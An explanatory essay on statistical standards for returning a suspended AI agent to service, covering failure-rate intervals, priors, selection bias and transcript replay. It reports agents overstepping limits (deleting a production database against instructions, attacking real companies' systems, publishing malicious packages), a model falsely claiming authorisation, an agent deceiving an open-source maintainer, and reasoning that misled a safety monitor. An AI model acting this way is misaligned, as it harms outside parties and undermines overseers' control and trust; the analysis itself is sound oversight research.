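# Statistical Standards for Returning a Suspended Stochastic Agent to Service

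## Rare samples and persistent dispositions

A stochastic agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, sending messages or issuing refunds, and may act differently when it meets the same situation twice because its outputs are sampled from a probability distribution. Sometimes such an agent does something harmful and its operator takes it out of service. Someone must then make the return decision, which is whether the agent goes back to work, fully or with limits. That decision depends on whether the harmful action was an unlikely sample that the agent would produce once in many thousands of attempts, or what the agent does nearly every time in a situation that seldom comes up, and a single incident is not enough to tell.

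*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. That single deletion is consistent with an assistant that would do this once in fifty thousand attempts under the same instructions and with the same database, and with one that would do it nine times in ten.

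### Why the same agent acts differently

Most current agents run on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder draws one according to those probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-support agent with four candidate next steps: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask a clarifying question (0.142) and deny the request (0.019). If the same customer makes the same request a hundred times, the agent will deny it about twice, though nothing about the customer or the agent has changed. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. The chance of a denial falls to about 0.001 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.079 at a temperature of 2.

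A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but an agent's surrounding software turns the text into an action, which changes what the agent sees next and where every later step starts. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much repeated attempts at the same task differ. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between attempts was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. When two attempts diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time.

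Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the most likely token, which removes the deliberate randomness but not all of the variation. Hydari and Iqbal explain that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the size of the batch can alter the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero where that setting was available, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on some runs.

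*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across graphics processors and batch sizes. It found a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. Hardware noise is therefore a poor explanation for a token that was already nearly impossible. It can, however, change which token is chosen early in an attempt when the probabilities are similar, and the harm can follow several steps later.

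### Contexts and rates

A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from start to finish. The context is everything the agent has received or seen when it acts: instructions, tools, surroundings and its own earlier steps. The context failure rate is the probability of the harmful action in one particular context. The overall failure rate is the share of runs in service that end in the harmful action, averaged over all contexts. It therefore depends on the service profile, the mix of contexts, with their frequencies, that the agent meets in real use. One formula joins the two rates:

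overall failure rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here each f is the share of runs in a given context, and each p is the failure rate in that context. The sum counts every run once only if all the contexts are defined at the same point in a run, and the start is the natural choice.

Suppose two agents each have an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs. Agent A fails at that rate in every context, so its overall rate is the same for any service profile. Agent B fails 80% of the time in one context that arises once in 8,000 runs, and never fails in any other, so its overall rate is 1/8,000 × 0.8 = 1/10,000.

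An operator cannot distinguish these agents by counting failures in service, however long the count continues. If contexts arrive independently, each run of either agent has the same chance of ending in harm, so the two counts follow the same distribution. A record of the context of each failure could distinguish them. Agent B's failures would all share a context, and an investigator comparing three of them would probably notice. But three failures take 30,000 runs on average, and an operator who suspends the agent after the first has only one failure to examine.

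The two agents need different remedies. For Agent B, the operator finds the bad context and blocks it, and the failure rate drops to zero. Blocking the context of Agent A's incident would prevent only one in 8,000 of its failures, if that context also made up one run in 8,000. Agent A needs either a safeguard that works in every context, such as a confirmation step before irreversible actions, or a judgement that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable.

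The two agents also respond differently to a change of customers. If new customers make Agent B's bad context a hundred times as common, its overall rate of harmful actions rises to 1 in 100, while Agent A's stays the same. Anyone who discovers that context and can create it on purpose gets the harmful action four times in five.

Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of average accuracy, that it cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They instead run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of successes. The score is 1 when all runs of a task agree and 0 when they split evenly. An agent that fails half its runs on every task scores 0, an agent that fails every run on half the tasks scores 1, and both have an accuracy of 50%. This works well when failures are common, but not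 when they are as rare as the ones here. Averaged over the service profile, Agent A would score 0.9996 and Agent B 0.9999.

Real agents can come close to the hypothetical Agent B. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 16 models on plain tasks and on versions of those tasks with a hazard added. Failures it labels "boundary-write" occurred in 0.5% of plain runs and 24.5% of runs with the matching hazard. "Authority-break" failures rose from 0.0% to 43.1%. If the authority hazard appeared in one service run in a thousand, the overall rate of that failure would be about 1 in 2,300, and nearly all of the failures would occur in the runs with the hazard. The 43.1% is an average over models, so some models may fail nearly every time they meet the hazard. A bad context is also not always a single feature that an investigator can look for. When several hazards were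 present together, 18.9% of the failures appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs.

### Two ends of a scale

A rare sample is a harmful action that was improbable even in the context where it happened. Every failure of Agent A is a rare sample. A persistent disposition is a high context failure rate in some identifiable set of contexts, even if those contexts seldom arise. Agent B has one even during the months when its bad context never comes up. "Disposition" here does not imply motives or an inner life. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "propensities" in much the same way, to mean systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour as distinct from its capabilities.

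Engineers of safety-critical systems draw a related distinction between a failure, which is a departure from expected behaviour, and the fault that caused it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that any failure in operation reveals an unanticipated fault, arrival rate, circumstance or hazard. Agent A's failure reveals an arrival rate and Agent B's reveals a circumstance, but an observer cannot tell which from the failure alone.

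Most real cases will fall between A and B. Agent C, for example, fails 2% of the time in a context that arises once in 200 runs, and never fails elsewhere.

| Agent | Where it fails | Context failure rate there | Overall failure rate | Expected failures in 100 new runs from the incident's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | every context | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| C | a context that arises in 1 run in 200 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
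| B | a context that arises in 1 run in 8,000 | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 80 |

Agent C's failure was unlikely even in its bad context, where 98 out of 100 runs go well. But that context makes the harm 200 times as likely as it ever is for Agent A, and blocking that context would fix Agent C completely. An investigator learns more by estimating the context's failure rate than by arguing over whether the failure was a fluke.

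The estimate depends on what counts as part of the context. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled run becomes exactly repeatable once an experimenter fixes the state of the random number generator, along with the model, the input and the computing conditions. If the context includes that state, every failure rate becomes 0 or 1, and no harm can be called rare. The definitions leave it out because no operator can recognise unlucky random numbers in advance and keep the agent away from them. For the same reason, a persistent disposition needs an *identifiable* set of contexts, which rules out a set defined only as "the contexts in which it happened to fail".

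The context includes the agent's own earlier steps, so the verdict depends on the point in the run from which one measures. Suppose that in one run in a hundred an agent adopts a false assumption at its second step, and then takes the harmful action nine times in ten. The failure rate is 0.9% measured from the start of a run, but 90% measured from the third step of a run that has already gone wrong. The incident began as a rare sample and ended in a persistent disposition. A repair could make the agent less likely to adopt the assumption, or less likely to take the harmful action once it has.

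Good behavior can also be the result of luck. In its September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, the AI developer Anthropic described a model that broke off an attack on outside systems. Later reruns suggested that the model's stopping "may have been a lucky outcome".

### Copies share the disposition

An operator can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, with the same instructions and tools. Apart from small numerical noise, copies in the same context have the same failure rate because they perform the same computation. Suspending the copy that did the harm therefore prevents very little further harm. If 1,000 copies make ten runs a day each, Agent A and Agent B both produce about one harmful action a day, and retiring one copy lowers that by a thousandth. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, objects to punishing single instances on the same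 grounds, because a user can open a new chat window and commit the same crime again.

It may be unclear which copy to retire. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, stress that agents copy, split, merge and vanish, so "which AI did it?" can be a hard question. The sensible unit for a return decision is the configuration, meaning the model with its instructions, tools and permissions, wherever it runs. A disposition that comes from the model itself may also appear in other products built on that model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many agents to run on a few similar models and therefore share failure modes.

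Running two copies in the same context does distinguish the agents. Two copies of Agent A both fail in one case out of 100 million. Two copies of Agent B both fail in 1/8,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 of cases, or one in 12,500. If a second copy repeats the work, and the system halts whenever only one copy attempts the harmful action, it catches nearly all of Agent A's failures but only a fifth of Agent B's.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, looked for such joint failures in a preregistered experiment of 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened this association significantly, which suggests that the shared model contributed to the overlap. Some of the overlap could still come from the handoff,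 since the second agent works on what the first passes along. The 90% figure comes from one 24-billion-parameter model in a two-agent arrangement and may not carry over to other systems.

### Two errors, and the evidence against them

Whoever decides whether to return a suspended agent to service can make the mistake of returning a dangerous agent or withholding a safe one. Inspectors who accept or reject batches of manufactured goods can make the same two errors, and they call the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, respectively. With the same evidence, a stricter rule for returning agents makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Reducing both risks requires more or better evidence.

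Returning an unsafe agent to service and withholding a safe one are seldom equally harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby treat risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so a more severe harm requires a lower failure rate. The harm from withholding a safe agent is easier to overlook. Its work goes undone or goes to a substitute whose failure rate may be higher.

Judging whether the agent is safe requires a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which it may return to service. Someone has to choose and defend this rate, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no established mechanism exists for validating the risks that developers accept before a release. Whoever chooses the rate also has to specify which failure rate it limits. Agents A, B and C all qualify under a tolerable overall rate of 1 in 5,000, but only Agent A qualifies if the failure rate also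 may not exceed 1% in any identifiable context.

Service profiles change, people can deliberately create a bad context, and Agent B repeatedly harms whoever works in that context. These reasons for the added condition seem strong enough to make an overall rate, on its own, a poor standard for return, though an insurer who covers average losses under a fixed service profile might see little point in the condition.

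The available evidence informs different parts of the formula. The incident record identifies one context with a failure rate above zero. Replay, which means running the agent again from that context or an edited or rebuilt version of it, estimates that rate. Clean runs, which are test runs in which the harmful action does not occur, put a ceiling on the overall rate if the test contexts match the service profile. Red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, can find other bad contexts but not how often they occur.

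Failure frequencies have to come from service logs that record the total number of runs as well as the number of failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, decline to compute rates from incident reports that lack a count of runs. They also require any reliability claim to include its definition of failure and its operating conditions, so a failure rate measured in one service profile is no evidence about another until someone compares the two profiles.

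If the operator has made a repair (retraining, new instructions, tighter permissions or added monitoring), the evidence must also show that the failure rate fell in the bad context without rising elsewhere. Every test result depends on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in service. This assumption can fail if the agent infers that it is being tested, which is called test recognition.

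## What a single failure says about the failure rate

Suppose an agent has made 100,000 runs, the operator has checked every one, and exactly one ended in the harmful action. The natural estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but agents with very different true rates could have produced this record. An agent with a true rate of 1 in a million would fail at least once in 100,000 runs about 10% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1 in 30,000 would fail at most once about 15% of the time.

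### The interval around one failure

A confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the record. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly, has two limits. For a 95% interval after one failure in n runs, the lower limit is the rate at which one or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which one failure or none would have a probability of 2.5%. With p for the failure rate, the limits solve these equations:

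lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

upper limit: (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.025

When n is large and p is small, the number of failures nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures, λ = np. The equations become 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and (1 + λ)e^(−λ) = 0.025, whose solutions are λ = 0.0253 and λ = 5.57. Dividing by n gives an interval for p of about 0.025/n to 5.6/n. For 100,000 runs, that is 1 in 3.9 million to 1 in 18,000.

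After one failure in a long record, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 220 times the lower limit. A longer record with still only one failure lowers both limits but keeps their ratio about the same. Only more failures reduce the ratio, to about 30 after two failures and 4 after ten. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if many operators computed such intervals from their own records, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

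The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are roughly normal. After one failure, it gives an interval from −0.96/n to 2.96/n, whose lower limit is impossible and whose upper limit is about half the exact one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations. With 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian or Wilson interval over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is an approximation that avoids impossible limits. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours it for pass-or-fail data. In that paper's comparison, the Wilson interval contained the true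 value 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case.

That advice suits ordinary benchmarks better than rare harms. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, so few of them were close to zero. After one failure in many runs, the Wilson interval goes from 0.18/n to 5.7/n. If the true rate is just below 0.18/n, only about 84% of Wilson intervals contain it. The Wilson and exact methods almost agree on the upper limit, so the choice hardly matters for judging whether the agent could be too dangerous. Someone arguing that the failure was a fluke relies on the lower limit and should use the exact interval.

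### How far the prior drives the answer

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate before the new data, and updates it with that data. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is roughly equivalent to *a* + *b* earlier runs, *a* of which failed. After one failure in *n* new runs, the parameters become *a* + 1 and *b* + *n* − 1, and the average of the updated distribution is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The table gives that average for four priors.

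| Prior (a, b) | Meaning | After 1 failure in 100 runs | After 1 failure in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Jeffreys prior, a common default | 1 in 67 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 1, 1 | every rate equally likely | 1 in 51 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1, 999,999 | strong belief in a rate near 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 550,000 |
| 10, 9,990 | fairly strong belief in a rate near 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 918 | 1 in 10,000 |

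After 100 runs, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost 10,000, and after 100,000 runs they still differ by a factor of 55. The estimates from the two default priors stay close throughout. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives a 95% interval with an upper limit of 5.6/n, the same as the exact method's. Default priors are appealing because they let the data dominate, but they leave out what the operator already knew.

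An operator might justify the optimistic prior in the third row by citing a million clean runs before release, but those runs support the prior only if they covered contexts like the incident's. Under that prior, the chance of any failure in the first 100 runs was about 1 in 10,000. A failure that early gives the operator more reason to doubt the prior than to conclude that the true rate is 1 in 500,000.

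### When nobody knows the number of runs

One failure can decisively distinguish between two candidate failure rates if the operator knows how many runs produced it. At a failure rate of p, the probability of exactly one failure in n runs is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Comparing this probability at rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 shows which rate fits the record better.

| Runs | Chance of exactly one failure at 1 in 100,000 | Chance at 1 in 1,000 | Favoured rate |
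|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 37% | 1 in 1,000, by 37 to 1 |
| 4,650 | 4.4% | 4.4% | neither |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 0.05% | 1 in 100,000, by 200 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ % | 1 in 100,000, by 10⁴¹ to 1 |

An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs should fail about 100 times in 100,000 runs. If it failed only once in that many runs, no reasonable prior would make the 1-in-1,000 rate plausible. A single failure in 1,000 runs, however, supports that rate.

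Now suppose the logs are missing, and the operator thinks the agent is equally likely to have made 1,000 runs or 100,000. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of exactly one failure is 18.9% at the lower rate and 18.4% at the higher. The operator can learn almost nothing from the failure about which rate is right, so Pan, Hong and Xie are right to insist on a count of runs.

### Anthropic's transcript searches

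Even an exact count of runs can be the wrong denominator for a failure rate. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in 141,006 runs where internet access was possible. The incidents involved six runs, four of them from a single evaluation.

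Six harmful runs in 141,006 is a rate of 1 in 23,500, with an exact 95% interval from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800. Three different models produced the six runs, and other models may have contributed to the 141,006, so this is not the failure rate of any particular agent. In a letter of September 2, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

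A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The company then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that passed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

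A failure rate should be calculated only from runs in which the harm was possible. Dividing seven harmful runs by 481 million transcripts gives 1 in 69 million. This apparent rate is about 2,900 times lower than July's, although the number of known harmful runs has gone up. The filter found no sign of internet access in 98% of the transcripts, and an agent without internet access cannot break into an outside system. Dividing by the remaining 9.2 million gives 1 in 1.3 million. Even that is not a rate per run, because the collection included logs of subagents (helpers that each do part of a larger task), so one run could leave several transcripts. Searching such a broad collection helps find missed incidents, but the July count, which Anthropic limited to runs with possible internet access, was a better denominator for estimating a rate.

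**Runs nobody checked.** The fourth incident dated from January, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that even a search on this scale did not find it until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally run automated review on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Sampling is harmless if the operator divides by the right number, which depends on how the failure was found. Someone who reviews a random 20,000 runs out of a million and finds one failure should estimate a rate of 1 in 20,000. If a customer's complaint revealed the failure instead, any of the million runs could have led to that complaint, so the denominator is a million multiplied by the unknown chance that a harmed customer complains.

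**Undetected failures.** If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the true rate is about twice the observed one, and both limits of the interval double. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Medicine has long had the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Regulatory guidance cited in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

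Anthropic's wide search found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is some evidence that it works. But four successes out of four are compatible with a detection rate as low as 40% at 95% confidence, and the people who designed the search knew what those incidents looked like.

A monitor's detection rate can also vary with the kind of failure. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and found that it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An operator who corrects for missed failures with a single average detection rate will therefore undercount failures accompanied by reasoning that misleads the monitor.

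**Failures clustered in one task.** The exact interval assumes that runs fail independently, but four of the six runs in the July count mistook the same real company for the same fictional target. These runs may also have influenced one another, since one model found accounts on the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Counting the four as one event leaves three events in 141,006 runs, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 47,000 and widens the interval to between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000. Standard corrections for clustering do not make intervals reliable in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from the central limit theorem missed their stated confidence level with or without the correction.

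Merging the four runs also hides how often that evaluation produces the harm, which is the most important information for a return decision. If the evaluation ran only four times, the context failure rate is at least 40% at 95% confidence. If it ran 4,000 times, the rate is about 0.1%, yet the figure of 1 in 23,500 is the same in both cases.

The naive rate measures how often tests on a mixture of models and exercises ended in harm, without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products. It would help someone planning more of the same tests. An operator deciding whether one of those models should work for customers needs the rate for that model, with its safeguards, in its own service profile.

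### Selection after an incident

Selecting agents for review because they failed also biases their observed failure rates upward. Suppose a company runs 1,000 different agent configurations 10,000 times each, and all have a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000. By chance alone, about 95 of them will fail at least once, giving each of those an observed rate of at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the true one. If the company suspends these 95, it will be suspending agents that are no worse than the other 905. Once returned to service, they would average only 0.1 failures each in their next 10,000 runs. Statisticians call this fall in the observed rate regression to the mean.

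The bias is present even with one agent if the operator stops counting at the first failure. Dividing 1 by the number of runs so far then overestimates the failure rate on average, because a failure in the first few runs gives a very high estimate. If the true rate is p, the average estimate is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p). For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 1 in 1,100.

Discarding the failure would be just as wrong. The statistician Herbert Robbins found a way to correct for selection by using the records of a whole population. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) describes his example from 1977, predicting taxi drivers' accidents next year from their accidents this year. Robbins assumed that each driver has a constant accident rate and that the rates come from one unknown distribution. *Nonparametric Shrinkage Estimation in High Dimensional Generalized Linear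 Models via Polya Trees* (2019) gives the resulting formula and applies it to car insurance claims:

expected events next year after y events this year = (y + 1) × (number of people with y + 1 events) / (number with y events)

Of the 9,461 policyholders in the insurance data, 7,840 made no claim in the year, 1,317 made one and 239 made two (*Quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes*, 2024). Someone with one claim can expect 2 × 239/1,317 = 0.36 claims the next year, and someone with none can expect 1,317/7,840 = 0.17. Inferring a rate of one claim a year from a single claim would overstate the rate almost threefold. A single claim is still a warning, because the expected rate is more than twice that of someone with no claims.

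An operator could do the same for AI agents with failure counts from many configurations, each run a similar number of times. A thousand copies of one configuration would not be enough, because they share a failure rate and so count as one driver. Few operators are likely to have enough separate configurations, and the rest would have to use judgement to set the size of the correction.

The argument from selection is weaker when the failure is of a new kind. Regression to the mean concerns kinds of failure that the population's records already cover, and a new kind may reveal a context that nobody had tested. Anthropic concedes that, before the incidents, it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Clean runs of other exercises, however many, do not measure the failure rate in that kind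 of exercise.

The reply and the argument from selection are about different rates. Suppose the agent with one failure in 100,000 runs had met the incident's context only that once. The exact interval for its overall failure rate still runs from 1 in 3.9 million to 1 in 18,000, and selection is a reason to expect a value below the observed 1 in 100,000. In the incident's context, however, the record is one failure in one run, and the exact interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Regression to the mean in the overall rate is therefore not grounds for dismissing the incident, because the failure rate in its context remains highly uncertain.

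The reply can also be abused, because any context is new if someone describes it in enough detail. A reviewer who believes that some feature of the incident caused the harm should search the logs for earlier runs with that feature. If 500 of them ended safely, the record for that context is one failure in 501 runs, and the failure rate is probably below about 1.1%. If the logs contain no such runs, they cannot narrow the range of plausible failure rates, and the operator has to run the agent in that context again to do so.

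## Replaying the incident

Replaying the incident with no real systems attached supplies those missing runs. It is the most direct test available of whether the failure was a rare sample or a persistent tendency, because the two would produce very different numbers of repeated failures.

In the incident's context, Agent A fails once in 10,000 attempts and Agent B eight times in ten. If the first replay ends in harm, it favours B by 0.8/0.0001, or 8,000 to 1. If it is clean, it favours A by 0.9999/0.2, or only 5 to 1, because B also avoids harm there one time in five. The incident favoured neither agent, since their overall failure rates are equal. An operator who initially thought A a thousand times likelier than B should therefore think B eight times likelier after one harmful replay. Five clean replays in a row favour A by about 3,100 to 1.

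Comparing A with B misleads when neither describes the suspended agent well. If one of ten replays ends in harm, the result favours A over B by about 240 to 1, even though A would fail exactly once in ten replays only about 0.1% of the time. Agent C, which fails 2% of the time in its bad context, fits the result 167 times better than A. Ruling out an agent like C takes many replays, because each clean one favours A over C by only 1.02 to 1, and 150 in a row favour A by only about 20 to 1.

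The count should leave out the original failure, to avoid the upward bias that comes from selection.

### Three ways to replay

The simplest method, called resampling, starts from the transcript, the log of everything the agent received and produced. An investigator cuts the transcript just before the harmful action, loads the earlier part into the same model with the same settings, and has the model generate the next step. Repeating this a hundred times gives a hundred draws from the distribution that produced the incident. Continuing for ten or fifty steps shows whether the agent would have abandoned the harmful course, but its tool calls then need responses. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic had another Claude model write those responses.

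The result of a replay depends on where in the run the investigator restarts the agent, since the failure rate can jump once the agent has adopted a false assumption. Resampling from several points shows where the run went wrong.

To find out why the agent failed, the investigator edits the transcript before resampling. The edit might add a warning to a tool's output, clarify an instruction, or supply the opening words of the model's reasoning for it to continue, a technique called prefilling. Comparing edited with unedited resamples shows the effect of that one change, as in a controlled trial. A persistent disposition requires an identifiable set of contexts, which the investigator can find the same way. If removing one feature lowers the failure rate from 80% to zero, the set probably consists of contexts with that feature.

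To measure how often the agent would reach the dangerous point in the first place, which resampling cannot show, the investigator rebuilds the scenario and runs the agent from its first step. Other software, often a second AI model, simulates the tools, websites and people. These runs start with nothing carried over from the incident, so they give a failure rate per run. But their context is new, and someone has to judge whether it is close enough to the original.

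### What changed the agents' conduct

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve hidden data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into a third party's system. Anthropic did not resample the Opus 4.6 incident.

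In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 generally called the internet a simulation. If that view explained the harm, evidence against it should have reduced the harm. Anthropic's researchers went back to the step where the model was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the system was real, and resampled five turns. The share of resamples in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

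The hints had not stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route. When the researchers added a line to a tool's output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, the model did not use that route in any resample, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The model was therefore not wholly indifferent to whether its target was real, but its context failure rate was high while the evidence left any room for doubt.

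The researchers also inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Without it, none of the resamples stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, 90% stopped at once. When it was one turn old, 55% stopped, and the share fell to 45% at two turns and 40% at three. Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. Distance might also explain the decline, because every turn pushed the reminder further back in the context. Either way, a rule that an agent reads at the start of a ten-hour run is probably much weaker than the same rule repeated just before a risky step.

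Opus 4.7's conduct depended on permission. It already described the target as a real company in its reasoning, and adding a record of a long-established business made almost no difference. The model engaged with the company's site in 67% of resamples with the record and 69% without it. When the site's own output included a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site without changing anything. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the rate fell to zero.

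The internal research model was the one that had broken off its attack, after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic resampled up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts, so its original decision to stop was unusual. In 75% of replays of the part where it debated whether the internet was a simulation, the model wrongly concluded that it was, so the misjudgement behind the attack was common.

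Prefilling the model's reasoning with a claim that the situation was real raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 100%, and prefilling it with a claim that the situation was a simulation lowered the rate to zero. With a neutral prefill, the rate was 14%. Unless the difference between 5.5% and 14% is due to chance, prefilling changes the model's behaviour somewhat regardless of the wording, so a neutral prefill is a fairer baseline than an unedited transcript.

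A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions leaves open whether the attack would eventually have stopped. If that chance is the same and independent for each stretch of ten actions, half of all such runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the decision to stop depends on something settled earlier in the run, many runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth, and only longer resamples could show it.

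This model's bad context also gave it no way to end the task. The researchers rewrote the instructions to include a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. In every resample, the model then abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its assigned target had gone offline.

### What the agent's own account is worth

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It said the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation, as their written reasoning suggested. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

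The resamples were one reason. Another was a test in which Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, while the model had clearly judged this in its reasoning for about 1% during the incident. The model could recognise the evidence, but something in its accumulated context, perhaps the plan it was already pursuing, changed how it interpreted that evidence.

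Questioning the model afterwards is not much more reliable. Investigators can cut a transcript at any step, insert a question and sample many answers, but the answers change with the question's wording. When Anthropic presented its question as a private note that operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Opus 4.7 at first claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

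Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For a return decision, resampling seems to deserve more trust, because the operator needs to know how often the agent acts harmfully, and resampling can estimate this by counting its actions. The agent's own explanations are still useful for deciding what to edit. Opus 4.7's claims that it had permission suggested the edits that changed its behavior. Mythos 5's references to a simulation also suggested an edit, but the result showed that they explained less of its behavior than they appeared to.

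### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access open and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One of those runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among 43 runs of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5.

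Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 36%. This is enough to reject a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in this exercise without a replay. The interval is somewhat too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and other material that later agents discovered and used. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents went out of bounds in some correctly specified runs as well.

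The most serious conduct occurred in one of 43 runs, when the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived the project's maintainer about it. The interval for the rate of such conduct is 0.06% to 12%. That range is consistent with either a fluke or a serious tendency, so replaying the run could help distinguish between them.

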